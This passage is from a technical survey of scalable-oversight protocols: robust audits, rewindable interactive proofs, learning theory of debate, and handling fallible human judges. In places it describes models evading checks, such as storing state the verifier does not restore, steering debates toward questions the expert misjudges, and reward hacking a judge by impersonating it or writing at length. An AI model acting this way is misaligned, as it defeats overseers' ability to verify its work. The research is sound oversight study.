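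### Conclusions that survive wrong verdicts

Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They consider this a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few verdicts could overturn would not mean much.

Suppose the conclusion that caffeine improves learning would survive any 100 changed verdicts among the 10,000, so ε is 1 per cent. The researcher can check it as follows:

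1. The model submits a verdict on every study.
2. A computer runs the statistics on these verdicts and confirms that they lead to the claimed conclusion.
3. The expert judges 299 studies, drawn at random after the model has submitted its verdicts.
4. The researcher accepts the conclusion if the expert agrees with the model on all 299.

If the conclusion is false, at least 101 of the submitted verdicts are wrong, and the chance that the sample includes none of them is below 5 per cent. The expert does the same work as in an ordinary audit, which would show only that most of the verdicts are right, but here the result supports the conclusion itself because the conclusion can withstand some wrong verdicts. If it could withstand only ten, the check would take about 2,400 judgements.

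The conclusion has to hold under the worst 100 changes, not just 100 typical ones. Leaving out the 100 studies with the largest benefits could shift the pooled result much further than leaving out 100 at random. For a simple average, a computer can find the 100 most damaging changes to the submitted verdicts without any human judgements. If those changes don't reverse the conclusion, then any set of verdicts that does must differ from the submitted one in more than 100 places. For more complicated statistics, finding the worst changes may be infeasible. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

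They also suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered mistakes, but the definition also covers wrong answers that are concentrated on the same study. Suppose three experts would judge each study, and the model's output is that the majority would call all 10,000 sound. Misreporting only two of the 30,000 answers could hide one flawed study. Finding at least one of the two misreported answers with 95 per cent confidence would take about 23,300 judgements, more than twice as many as with one expert per study.

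An honest model that makes occasional mistakes does better in this check than in a debate. If it is 99.99 per cent accurate and its errors are independent, it passes about 97 per cent of the time, whereas its chance of producing a flawless transcript in a debate is 37 per cent.

### A record too long to read

A computer can easily read 10,000 verdicts and repeat the statistics. The protocols in "How to Avoid Debate" are for computations that are too long for the verifier to repeat. When the computation fixes all its questions to the oracle in advance, the protocol works like this:

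1. The model runs the computation and keeps a record of every question and answer.
2. The model and the verifier carry out an interactive proof of proximity, a conversation about a long string of which the verifier reads only a few entries. If no record close to this one leads to the claimed output, the verifier very probably rejects it.
3. The model reveals the entries that the verifier wants to read, and the expert answers the same questions.
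4. A standard interactive proof confirms that the computation really asks these questions. This step doesn't involve the oracle, because the questions don't depend on its answers.

The expert answers on the order of σ/ε questions, where 2^−σ is the failure probability. The number of questions in a random audit scales the same way with ε and the required confidence, so the protocol saves computation but no human judgements. The protocol's guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power.

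Chen and colleagues also show that one question would be enough if the oracle's answers followed a low-degree polynomial, even for a computation that isn't robust. The model commits to one polynomial for the questions and one for the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at one random point. This could work for a database, which has a standard extension to a polynomial, but an expert couldn't answer the question because a random point would almost never correspond to a real study.

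### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Suppose the researcher first has the model judge which studies are sound. The researcher then pairs the sound ones in order, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and has the model judge whether the two studies in each pair used comparable exams. One wrong verdict about soundness near the start of the list shifts all the later pairs. The model could then correctly answer thousands of questions about the wrong pairs.

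The definition of robustness accounts for this. After each changed answer, the computation recomputes its later questions and the oracle answers them truthfully. Only the deliberate changes count towards ε, so a wrong answer that replaces thousands of later questions counts as one change. Fewer conclusions are robust under this definition because they have to survive such changes.

If the model can submit its whole record, the number of judgements stays the same. A computer confirms that every question follows from the earlier answers, and the expert checks 299 random entries. If the record is too long to read, the verifier needs a separate proof of proximity for each level of questions. Such a proof shows only that the questions follow from some list of verdicts close to the correct one. The model could switch between two pairings by counting one early study as sound or flawed, depending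 on which entries the verifier requests.

To prevent this, the model first sends a checksum of each level's questions and answers. Chen and colleagues choose the checksums so that two different lists close to the correct one never share a checksum, which holds the model to a single list. With d levels, the number of judgements is on the order of σd/ε, up to logarithmic factors. In their analysis, this number grows mainly in proportion to d·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d), so three levels take about 5.5 times as many judgements as one level, and ten levels about 29 times as many.

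Cryptography removes this increase. The model sends a hash of its whole record. The hash is a short fingerprint designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second record that matches it. The model then proves that the hashed record leads to the claimed output, and the verifier checks 2/ε random entries with the expert. For ε = 1 per cent, the verifier uses 200 judgements and misses the errors in a false record at most 13.5 per cent of the time. With 299 judgements, this falls to at most 5 per cent, however many levels there are.

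The guarantee now holds only if the model cannot break the hash function. Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rest on such assumptions while AI systems are getting better at attacking them. They cite results discovered by AI, still under review, that would weaken a different assumption, that discrete logarithms on elliptic curves are hard to compute.

### Rewinding the model

A model is a program, so whoever runs it can save its state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to hold the model to one record without cryptography.

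Suppose the model's count of sound studies is 6,200, and the verifier asks how many of them are in the first half of the pile. The model answers 3,300. If the verifier then asks about the second half, the model can answer 2,900 to match its total. But if the verifier first restores the model to its state before the first question, the model has no record of its earlier answer. It could still have prepared false numbers that add up, but it could not adjust them in response to earlier questions. Cross-examining separate copies of a debater serves the same purpose.

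The full protocol, a rewindable interactive proof, works as follows:

1. The model runs the computation and records all the intermediate results, including the oracle's answers. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in many places, and keeps the result to itself.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state.
3. The verifier asks for one symbol of the encoded record, restores the snapshot, asks for another symbol and so on.
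4. From these symbols and some further messages, which it reads in the same way, the verifier checks that the record is consistent and leads to the claimed output.
5. The verifier picks some of the computation's questions to the oracle at random and recovers them from the record along with the model's answers. The expert answers the same questions, and the verifier accepts if all the answers match.

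One run takes (ln 6)/ε human judgements, rounded up, which is 180 for ε = 1 per cent. It accepts a false conclusion with probability at most one third. Three runs reduce this to less than 4 per cent and take 540 judgements. Half of the one-third bound comes from the computer's checks in steps 3 to 5, which can be made more reliable without more human judgements. If those checks are almost perfect, a single run of about 300 judgements gives 95 per cent confidence.

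The number of judgements doesn't grow with the number of levels of questions, and the guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power. The verifier also needs less computing time than in the earlier protocols. It processes the program once, and after that its running time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε.

Rewinding the model doesn't help if the conclusion isn't robust. The model can judge the only flawed study to be sound after every restore, so the researcher still needs 9,500 judgements to find the error.

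### Whether real models meet the assumptions

The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. A language model that runs offline, with all its memory in the text it is processing, comes close to avoiding this problem, because the verifier can delete the later messages and continue from an earlier point. An agent that can write files, search the web or send messages avoids it only if the operator can undo all these actions. The snapshot also has to include the model's source of random numbers.

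The verifier must therefore control the machine that the model runs on. A researcher who reaches a company's model over the internet can't tell whether the company has restored it. Guan and colleagues suggest trusted hardware, or a virtual machine whose state the verifier can save.

An honest model also has to produce an exact record in which every step follows from the earlier ones. Ordinary software could do the encoding, but the researcher has to specify the whole computation, including every point where it consults the expert. A model that recognises invented data from many faint signs may be unable to supply such a computation. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check a task when the verifier has no description of the computation.

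Guan and colleagues tested how many oracle answers their protocol needs on a much simpler task. The oracle was an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, as in the first debate experiment. Each computation ran the classifier on between 256 and about 67 million random views of one image and reported whether most of its guesses were a particular digit. At every size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 answers from the classifier for a failure probability of at most 2^−40. These computations were very robust, with a median ε of about 30 per cent. For the meta-analysis, where ε = 1 per cent, the experiment's formula for the number of random checks gives about 2,800 judgements.

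The verifier used less computing time than running the computation directly only when there were at least about seven million views. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the direct computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table, so these ratios would be more favourable with a slower oracle.

This experiment is weak evidence about whether real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which ε was at least 12.5 per cent at the smallest size. They also concede that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result from about as many random views without a prover. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier ones, and the computations tested here did neither. The prover was an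 ordinary program rather than a language model, so the experiment didn't test whether a language model could produce an exact record or whether an operator could erase every trace of earlier questions. The resource estimates also count nothing for each restore, although restoring a large model means copying its state before every question.

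## Training debaters on a judge's verdicts

Most of the schemes so far check a model after training. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for training models, but the theorems about debate assume that an honest debater already has the correct answer and arguments that will convince the judge. A model in training has to learn the answer and the arguments from the verdicts on its own debates.

Lechner and colleagues treat this as a learning problem. They expect an AI system's advantage over people to come less from computing power than from what it has learned about the world. They ask how many wrong answers two debaters give before learning the correct rule, if the debaters see one verdict per debate and never the true answer. The number of wrong answers can be much smaller than the number of human judgements the training takes.

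### One verdict per round

The two debaters are the Proposer and the Responder. Each round goes as follows:

1. The environment picks a case, such as a study.
2. The Proposer states a label, sound or flawed.
3. The debaters take turns presenting n arguments each.
4. The expert gives her verdict, sound or flawed, and both debaters see it.

A round is a mistake if the Proposer's label differs from the correct answer. The debaters can't tell from the verdict whether a round was a mistake, because an expert who hears only bad arguments may reach the wrong verdict.

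The expert's way of judging is a function v, called a verifier, from a study and a debate to a verdict. When each side presents one argument, v validates a rule h if every study x has exactly one label y that the Proposer can defend against any reply, and h(x) is that label:

h(x) = y exactly when some argument p gives v(x, p, r) = y for every reply r.

In longer debates, "some argument" and "every reply" alternate n times. If the debaters knew the expert's verifier v, the earlier theorems about debate with a known judge would apply, and the Proposer would never have to make a mistake. Here they know only a verifier class V, a set of possible verifiers that includes v.

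### The debate learning dimension

Suppose all the studies used the same exam of 20 questions. If one question is faulty, every study is flawed; otherwise, every study is sound. In each round, each debater points to a question, and the expert's verdict is "flawed" if either question is faulty. The class V has 21 verifiers, one for each possible faulty question and one for an exam without faults.

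Debaters who cooperate can test two new questions per round, so they need at most ten rounds. If the Proposer alternates between the two labels until the debaters have the answer, it makes at most five mistakes. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer, because after nine verdicts of "sound" the debaters have tested at most 18 questions and both answers are still possible. Each of the nine labels is wrong under one of the two answers, so under one of them at least five labels are wrong.

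Lechner and colleagues generalise this argument with a debate tree, which is a complete plan for the environment. For every possible sequence of labels and arguments, it fixes the verdicts and the next study. Each path through the tree must be consistent with at least one verifier in V. For a path q, let H_q be the set of rules that are still possible after its verdicts, and let m(h, q) be the number of labels on the path that are wrong if h is the correct rule. The debate learning dimension is

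d = max over trees of [min over paths q of (max over h in H_q of m(h, q))],

where the first maximum is strictly a supremum. The environment picks the tree, the debaters' choices pick the path, and the environment finally picks the remaining rule that makes the most labels wrong. For the exam, d is 5.

When d is finite, it is exactly the best mistake bound for deterministic, cooperating debaters whose judge makes no errors. The proof has two parts:

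- **They can't do better.** The environment follows a tree that achieves d. Whatever the debaters do, some rule that fits all the verdicts makes at least d of their labels wrong, and that rule could be the correct one.
- **They can do this well.** In each round, the debaters choose the label and arguments that minimise the largest total number of mistakes, past and future, that any remaining rule could still give them. This total is at most d at the start and never rises.

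The total has to include past mistakes because the debaters never find out which labels were wrong. They have to keep a separate tally for every rule that is still possible. For a language model, working through all possible continuations would be infeasible, so the result shows what is achievable in principle but isn't a usable training method.

Debaters who choose their arguments at random can do much better than d suggests. Suppose all studies have the same correct label, and each new study allows four combinations of arguments, exactly one of which misleads the expert. If the debaters are deterministic, the environment can be set up so that their combination is the misleading one in any chosen set of studies. Any sequence of verdicts is then possible, so d is infinite. If they pick a combination at random, the verdict is correct three quarters of the time. A Proposer that always states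 the majority of the earlier verdicts then makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the training lasts.

### Opponents and partners

In the usual form of debate, the debaters are opponents. The Proposer loses a round if the verdict differs from its label, and the Responder loses if the verdict matches that label. Lechner and colleagues show that minimising worst-case losses is a poor goal for the Responder.

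Their example repeats one question, such as whether study 4,127 is sound. The Proposer can cite the study's data or its abstract, only one of which is decisive. If the Proposer cites the decisive source, the expert reaches the correct verdict whatever the Responder replies; otherwise she repeats whatever the Responder tells her. At the start, the debaters know neither the correct label nor which source is decisive.

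The Proposer's best strategy is to pick one of the four combinations of label and source at random, keep it until it loses a round, and then pick another that it hasn't tried. The outcome depends on the Responder:

- **It always contradicts the Proposer.** Every combination except the right one then loses the first time the Proposer uses it. The Proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average before it finds the right one, so it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.
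- **It always agrees with the Proposer.** With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong label and the weak source. The expert repeats the wrong label, the Proposer wins, and it makes the same mistake in every later round. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is therefore at least T/4. The Proposer can also reach this combination on its second try, which raises the number to about T/3.

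A Responder that always agrees still counts as optimal if strategies are judged by their worst-case losses. If the Proposer starts with the right combination, the Responder loses all T rounds whatever it does, so every strategy has the same worst case.

Lechner and colleagues therefore replace losses with regret. They call a round irrefutable if the Proposer has the right label and arguments that win against any reply. The Responder's regret is the number of rounds it loses minus the number of irrefutable rounds, which it couldn't have won. The Proposer's regret is simply the number of rounds it loses, because a Proposer that knew the judge would lose none. Since exactly one debater loses each round, the two regrets add up to the number of rounds that are not irrefutable. All mistakes happen in those rounds, so

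mistakes ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret.

The Responder that always contradicts has zero regret, unlike the one that always agrees. But the failure in this example is fragile. If the agreeable Responder contradicted the Proposer just once while the Proposer was stuck on the wrong label, the Responder would win the round and the Proposer would change its answer. Training that rewards winning would probably teach the Responder to do this.

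A second example is meant to show that opponents can fail even when they minimise regret. Study 4,127 may come up many times, and the expert always judges it correctly, whatever the debaters argue. The debaters know that all the other studies are sound. Each of these may come up only once, and for each the Proposer has two possible defences. The Responder can defeat one of them, and the Proposer can't tell which.

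If every study is new, the Proposer can't avoid losing half the rounds on average. Any strategy that never does worse than this is worst-case optimal. One such strategy ignores earlier verdicts and guesses the label of study 4,127 afresh each time. If only study 4,127 comes up, a Proposer using this strategy makes a mistake in half the rounds on average. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because the first verdict on that study reveals its label.

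An opposed Proposer could also remember the first verdict. It would then make at most one mistake, and its worst-case regret would be the same. The example shows only that optimal opponents may fail, so it does not support Lechner and colleagues' claim that learning in such cases is impossible for opposed debaters.

### From mistakes to human judgements

Every round takes one human judgement, whether or not the Proposer makes a mistake. In the exam example, five mistakes correspond to ten judgements, and the debaters know when they have finished. In general, the number of judgements has no such limit. In the second example, d is 1, but study 4,127 might not come up until round 5,000,000, so the debaters could go 4,999,999 rounds without a mistake and then make one.

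Debaters and their developers can't count mistakes as an ordinary online learner can, because they aren't shown the true label after each prediction. When a long run of verdicts matches the Proposer's labels, the Proposer may have learned the rule, or it may be stuck on the wrong label with a Responder that agrees with it.

A mistake bound limits the error rate if the studies are independent random draws from one distribution. Each round tests the Proposer's current rule on a fresh study. If the Proposer makes at most d mistakes in T rounds, the expected error rate, averaged over the rules it used, is at most d/T. With d = 5, 500 verdicts are enough to bring this bound down to 1 per cent. If the researcher picks one of these rules at random and wants 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent, the simplest argument, which uses Markov's inequality, requires 10,000 verdicts.

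She could instead stop earlier and audit the final rule with 299 judgements, if an expert can judge the studies directly. But debate is meant for questions that experts can't judge this way. For those, each audited case would need its own debate, and the verdict would be reliable only if the debaters argued well.

### Corrupted verdicts

Now suppose an adversary can make up to k verdicts differ from those the expert's verifier would give. In the exam example, the adversary can make the expert overlook the faulty question the first k times a debater points to it. The debaters then can't rule out a question until they have tested it k + 1 times. For an exam with 4d questions, this takes 2d(k + 1) rounds. The argument from the error-free case shows that deterministic debaters can be made to give the wrong label in d(k + 1) of those rounds.

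Lechner and colleagues use this class to prove that, for every d, there is a verifier class on which every learner makes on the order of kd mistakes, even if it chooses at random. They also give a strategy for any class of dimension d that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average:

1. The debaters run 4k separate copies of the best error-free strategy.
2. The Proposer states the label that most copies favour.
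3. The debaters use the arguments of one randomly chosen copy, and only that copy learns from the verdict.

At most k copies receive a corrupted verdict. An uncorrupted copy favours the wrong label in at most d of the rounds in which it is chosen, so the chosen copy is both uncorrupted and wrong in at most 4kd rounds in total. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those are uncorrupted. The randomly chosen copy is then one of these uncorrupted, wrong copies with probability at least 1/4, so the majority is wrong at most 4 × 4kd = 16kd times on average. The debaters must know k, or an upper limit on it, before they start.

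Ordinary online learning is much less sensitive to corrupted labels. Its counterpart of d is the Littlestone dimension L, the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner that sees error-free labels. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, prove that with k corrupted labels the best randomised learner makes

k + Θ(√(kL) + L)

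mistakes, where Θ hides constant factors. For deterministic learners, the leading term is 2k. In both bounds L multiplies only the smaller terms, while in debate d can multiply k itself.

The table compares the two for k = 1,000 and a dimension of 5. The values for ordinary online learning are calculated with the unstated constants set to one. The constant in the theorem for debate is also unstated, so the lower bounds in the second row come from counting directly in the exam example.

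| Setting | Deterministic learner | Randomised learner (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning, L = 5 | about 2,076 mistakes | about 1,076 |
| Debate about the 20-question exam, d = 5 | at least 5,005 | at least 2,502 |
| Debate, any class with d = 5 | no bound given | at most 80,000 |

If training lasts 100,000 rounds, 1,000 corrupted verdicts are 1 per cent of verdicts. The randomised learner in ordinary online learning then errs in about 1.1 per cent of rounds, while deterministic debaters in the exam example err in at least 5 per cent. With an exam of 200 questions, d is 50, and corrupting 1 per cent of verdicts can keep the debaters' error rate at one half throughout training. The upper bound of 80,000 mistakes is useless over 100,000 rounds, because random guessing would produce only 50,000.

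*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) finds a similar gap in another protocol, where the learner receives explanations based on features of the cases. There too, the dimension that determines the best bound in the error-free case doesn't determine the best bound under errors.

The adversary in the exam example does so much damage because it corrupts the only kind of verdict that is informative. If the expert instead overlooked the fault at random one time in a hundred and never raised a false alarm, the debaters could go through the 20 questions twice. With 20 verdicts, they would have a 99.99 per cent chance of finding the fault.

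### Experiments with trained debaters

Opposed debaters have done better in practice than one might expect from the two examples. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style maths problems. The model played both a solver and a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The experimenters had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

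With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for a model trained on the same judge's verdicts without one. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The difference grew later in training, because the model without a critic learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated it, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. The judge could solve only about 66 per cent of the problems itself, so many of its verdicts were probably wrong, but the debaters still learned. These results come from one type of problem, with four debate runs and three runs without a critic.

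In the training without a critic, a developer with the true answers could stop at the peak, before the decline, but one who sees only the verdicts would see the reward rising and continue. Such training can also use many judgements. The judge voted eight times on every sampled debate, so using human judges would have taken eight human judgements per debate.

Cooperation is harder to train than the theorems suggest. Cooperating debaters share the goal of minimising mistakes, and nobody can compute a reward for that without the true answers. Instructing them to cooperate is not enough, because the reward can teach them something else. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it only when the solver lost votes, so it learned to object to almost everything. In a separate test, they used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right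 verdict. This critic was close to a cooperative Responder, but it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or changed its verdict too rarely. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that a single model trained to answer before and after seeing a debate improved both alone and in debates, but its rewards came from verifiable answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a critic that is free to agree or disagree, without training it. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, this critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a measure of how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing the proposer alone. It made no measurable difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.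 Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a cooperative critic apparently helps little if it can't recognise wrong answers better than the judge can.

Opposed training also needed word limits to work. In early runs without them, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The bound of 16kd does not protect against this kind of bias. If the judge is wrong whenever the critic writes at length, the critic can cause a corrupted verdict in every round, and k grows as long as training continues.

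## Human judges who err or contradict themselves

Nearly every number so far depends on the assumption that the expert is always right. Suppose instead that she is wrong 10 per cent of the time. How much this matters depends on whether she or other experts would repeat her mistakes. Her errors are independent if getting a study wrong once makes her no more likely to get it wrong again, so she will probably be right on the second attempt. They are persistent if she repeats the same mistake however often she judges the same study. They are systematic if most other experts make the same mistake on the same recognisable kind of study. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors.

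### An audit with independent errors

The zero-failure audit no longer works, because even a perfect model would almost certainly fail it. If the expert has a 90% chance of agreeing with each correct mark, the chance of agreeing with all 299 is 0.9^299, or about 2 in 100 trillion.

The researcher therefore has to allow some disagreements. If η is the expert's error rate and e is the model's, a single judgement disagrees with the mark with probability

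η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e = η + (1 − 2η)e.

With η = 10 per cent, she disagrees with a perfect model on 10 per cent of studies and with a model that has an error rate of 1 per cent on 10.8 per cent. By the normal approximation, telling these apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction takes

n = 1.645²·(√(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.108 × 0.892))²/0.008²,

or about 15,800 judgements. This is 53 times as many as with an expert who never errs.

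It also requires knowing η almost exactly. An expert with a 10.8 per cent error rate disagrees with a perfect model as often as an expert with a 10 per cent error rate disagrees with a model that is wrong on 1 per cent of studies. No number of single judgements can distinguish these two cases. The researcher could estimate η by asking each question twice, since two independent answers differ with probability 2η(1 − η), but telling 10 per cent from 10.8 per cent would take about 10,200 pairs of judgements.

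Majority votes require fewer judgements. If the expert judges each study 13 times, the majority is wrong about once in 10,000 studies. A perfect model passes an audit of 299 studies 97 per cent of the time. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent still passes at most 5 per cent of the time, because the occasional wrong majority only adds disagreements. With 11 votes per study, a perfect model would fail more than 8 per cent of the time. The audit therefore takes 13 × 299 = 3,887 judgements.

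Most of these votes confirm marks that nobody disputes. The researcher can save them as follows:

1. The expert judges each study once.
2. If she agrees with the mark, the researcher moves on.
3. If she disagrees, she judges the study nine more times, and the majority of the nine decides.
4. The model fails if any majority goes against it.

A wrong mark is caught if the expert spots it the first time and the majority then confirms it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899. If the model has an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of catching an error in each randomly drawn study is therefore at least 0.00899. The chance of catching none in 332 studies is at most (1 − 0.00899)^332, which is just under 5 per cent, so 332 studies are enough. If the model is perfect, the expert wrongly disputes about 33 marks, and the audit takes about 630 judgements (332 + 9 × 33.2). Stopping each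 vote as soon as five answers agree reduces this to about 516. A perfect model again passes 97 per cent of the time.

| Audit for ε = 1% and δ = 5% | Judgements | What the researcher must know about η |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who never errs | 299 | It is zero |
| One judgement per study | about 15,800 | Its exact value |
| 13 votes on every study | 3,887 | It is at most 10% |
| Nine extra votes on disputed marks | about 630 for a perfect model | It is at most 10% |

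### Learning and computing with noisy answers

An unknown error rate is less of a problem if the researcher can assume that one of her candidate rules is correct. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Philip Laird studied a learner who simply picks the rule that disagrees least often with the noisy verdicts. The formula above shows why this works. Noise affects every rule in the same way, so the correct rule has the lowest expected rate of disagreement for any η below one half. If η_b is an upper limit on η, below one half, and the class contains N rules, the learner needs at most

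(2/(ε²(1 − 2η_b)²))·ln(2N/δ)

random examples.

For the 2^20 lists of features, with ε = 1 per cent, δ = 5 per cent and η_b = 10 per cent, the bound is about 548,000 judgements, compared with 1,678 without noise. It is high mainly because the proof estimates every rule's disagreement rate separately. Comparing rules directly can take far fewer judgements. If only two rules remain and one of them is correct, the expert can judge a single study on which they differ, and the majority of three votes on that study is right 97 per cent of the time.

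Schemes that ask few questions also need few extra judgements to correct for independent errors. A debate decided by one judgement needs only three votes for the same accuracy. The four chosen questions about the three-feature rule need five votes each, or 20 judgements, to keep the total risk below 5 per cent.

If a procedure asks T questions, repeating each one on the order of log(T/δ) times makes the whole set of answers reliable. In *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994), Uriel Feige and colleagues showed when this logarithmic factor can be avoided. Binary search among n values still takes only on the order of log n questions, because the searcher can backtrack when later answers contradict earlier ones. Finding out whether any of n marks is wrong takes on the order of n questions, while finding out whether the number of wrong marks is odd or even takes on the order of n·log n, because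 every answer has to be right.

If the expert votes 19 times on each of the 10,000 studies, she can answer the odd-or-even question at 95 per cent confidence with 190,000 judgements. To check that no mark is wrong, she can judge every study twice, then vote 17 more times on each study where either judgement differs from the mark. This takes about 52,000 judgements if the model is perfect.

### When the same mistake comes back

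Repeating a question doesn't correct an error the expert makes every time. If she always misreads a study's statistics in the same way, 13 votes from her contain no more information than one. If she makes such errors on 10 per cent of studies, a perfect model will seem to be wrong on those studies, and a model that passes will have copied her mistakes.

The researcher can ask 13 different experts instead. If their blind spots are unrelated to one another, the audit works as before and takes the same 3,887 judgements. The total falls to about 630 if ten experts share the work and nine of them vote only on disputed marks.

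But experts find some studies harder than others. Suppose 95 per cent of the studies are ordinary and the rest are crossover trials, and each expert errs on 7 per cent of the ordinary studies and two thirds of the crossover trials. The average error rate is still 10 per cent. The majority of 13 experts is almost never wrong about ordinary studies, but it is wrong about 90 per cent of the crossover trials, and so about 4.5 per cent of all studies. Adding more experts would raise this towards 5 per cent, because a larger panel is more likely to get a study wrong when each member is more likely than not to get it wrong.

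The researcher can also get around persistent errors by asking different questions. To check that random allocation is on the list of required features, she had the expert judge one study that lacked only that feature. She can instead choose five studies that lack it and differ in the 17 features that the model's rule ignores. If the rule is right, all five are flawed. If the expert's mistakes are scattered at random over the possible patterns, the majority of the five answers is wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. This method relies on the assumed form of the rule to connect the answers to different questions, whereas a random audit assumes no such connection.

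Research on fallible membership oracles studies this situation formally. Angluin and Donna Slonim (1994) considered an oracle that answers "I don't know" on a fixed, randomly chosen set of cases. Their algorithm still learns monotone DNF formulas in expected polynomial time. These formulas are rules such as "sound if it has a control group and random allocation, or at least 500 participants". Angluin, Mārtiņš Kriķis, Robert Sloan and György Turán (1997) let an adversary choose the cases and give wrong answers on them. Monotone DNF formulas remain learnable, in time that also grows polynomially with the length of a description of the misjudged cases.

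Both results also require the oracle to answer equivalence queries correctly, which is hard to arrange with human judges. If the researcher replaces an equivalence query with a random audit, the same fallible expert has to judge the audited studies.

### Systematic errors and Irving's proposal

An average error rate is a poor guide to the effect of systematic errors, because the model can influence which questions reach the expert. Suppose the expert approves every industry-funded study and as a result misjudges a tenth of all the studies. A random audit would encounter the error in one study in ten. But a model debating dishonestly can base its whole argument on the studies she misjudges, so that she is wrong about every question that matters.

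Training can have the same effect even if the model doesn't plan it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates a model's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that AI systems' outputs will be more correlated than people's work, because the systems share weights, data and training methods.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) starts from a computation that consults people and would give a safe answer if they never made mistakes. He then assumes that they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. Here ε bounds the human judges' error rate, not the learned rule's.

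His protocol is an asymmetric debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most a share ε of the questions in μ as misjudged, and he may replace the human answer to any marked question with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives every possible choice of misjudged questions.

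Suppose Alice claims that most of the 10,000 studies are sound, the experts would call 6,200 of them sound, and μ gives each study the same weight. With ε = 10 per cent, Bob can reverse 1,000 verdicts, which leaves 5,200 studies judged sound, so Alice wins. With ε = 15 per cent, he can reduce the number to 4,700, and Alice loses. Her loss doesn't prove that most of the studies are flawed. In a comment on UK AISI's research agenda, Irving says the protocol should detect when a choice of misjudged questions could flip the answer, and should then report uncertainty. One way is to hold a second debate on the opposite claim and report uncertainty if neither claim can be defended.

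The claim that all 10,000 studies are sound can never win, because Bob can defeat it by reversing a single verdict. Chen and colleagues exclude such claims from their checks of a single model for the same reason.

Bob's classifier is far too large to write down, so Irving represents it by a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. A computer asks Cliff about each question separately, restoring the copy every time. It also samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. None of this takes human judgements, so a debate that needed one judgement still needs at most one. But Cliff must work out in advance which answers to reject throughout the debate, which may be very hard. Irving doesn't know how to build Cliff up gradually instead, because different branches of an argument can ask overlapping questions. With limited computing power, the guarantee would cover only sets of errors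 with a short enough description.

The choice of μ is a more basic problem. People may be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters may send them only questions from the other 1 per cent. Irving notes that developers can always observe the distribution of questions that debaters produce. Developers would still need evidence that people answer those questions well, and would have to collect it again whenever further training changed the debaters' behaviour.

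Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could verify ε without correct answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time. If a team agreed with the expert on all 29 of 29 random questions, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that they differ on fewer than 10 per cent of such questions. This comparison would miss mistakes that the team and the expert share. Irving also suggested raising ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". That gives a workable setting but doesn't show that the experts' error rate is below it.

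Dai also objected that all the questions relevant to one dispute may together make up a tiny share of μ. If μ covers every question anyone might ask about the 10,000 studies, Bob could reject everything that bears on study 4,127 and stay well within ε. The protocol would then report uncertainty about almost every narrow question. Irving's reply didn't address this objection. Answering it seems to require a separate μ, and a separate estimate of ε, for each kind of dispute.

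### Checks that the human may carry out wrongly

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes human error with two separate numbers. The first, q, is the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person executes the check correctly. Since a badly executed check might always pass, a false claim passes with probability at most

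q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

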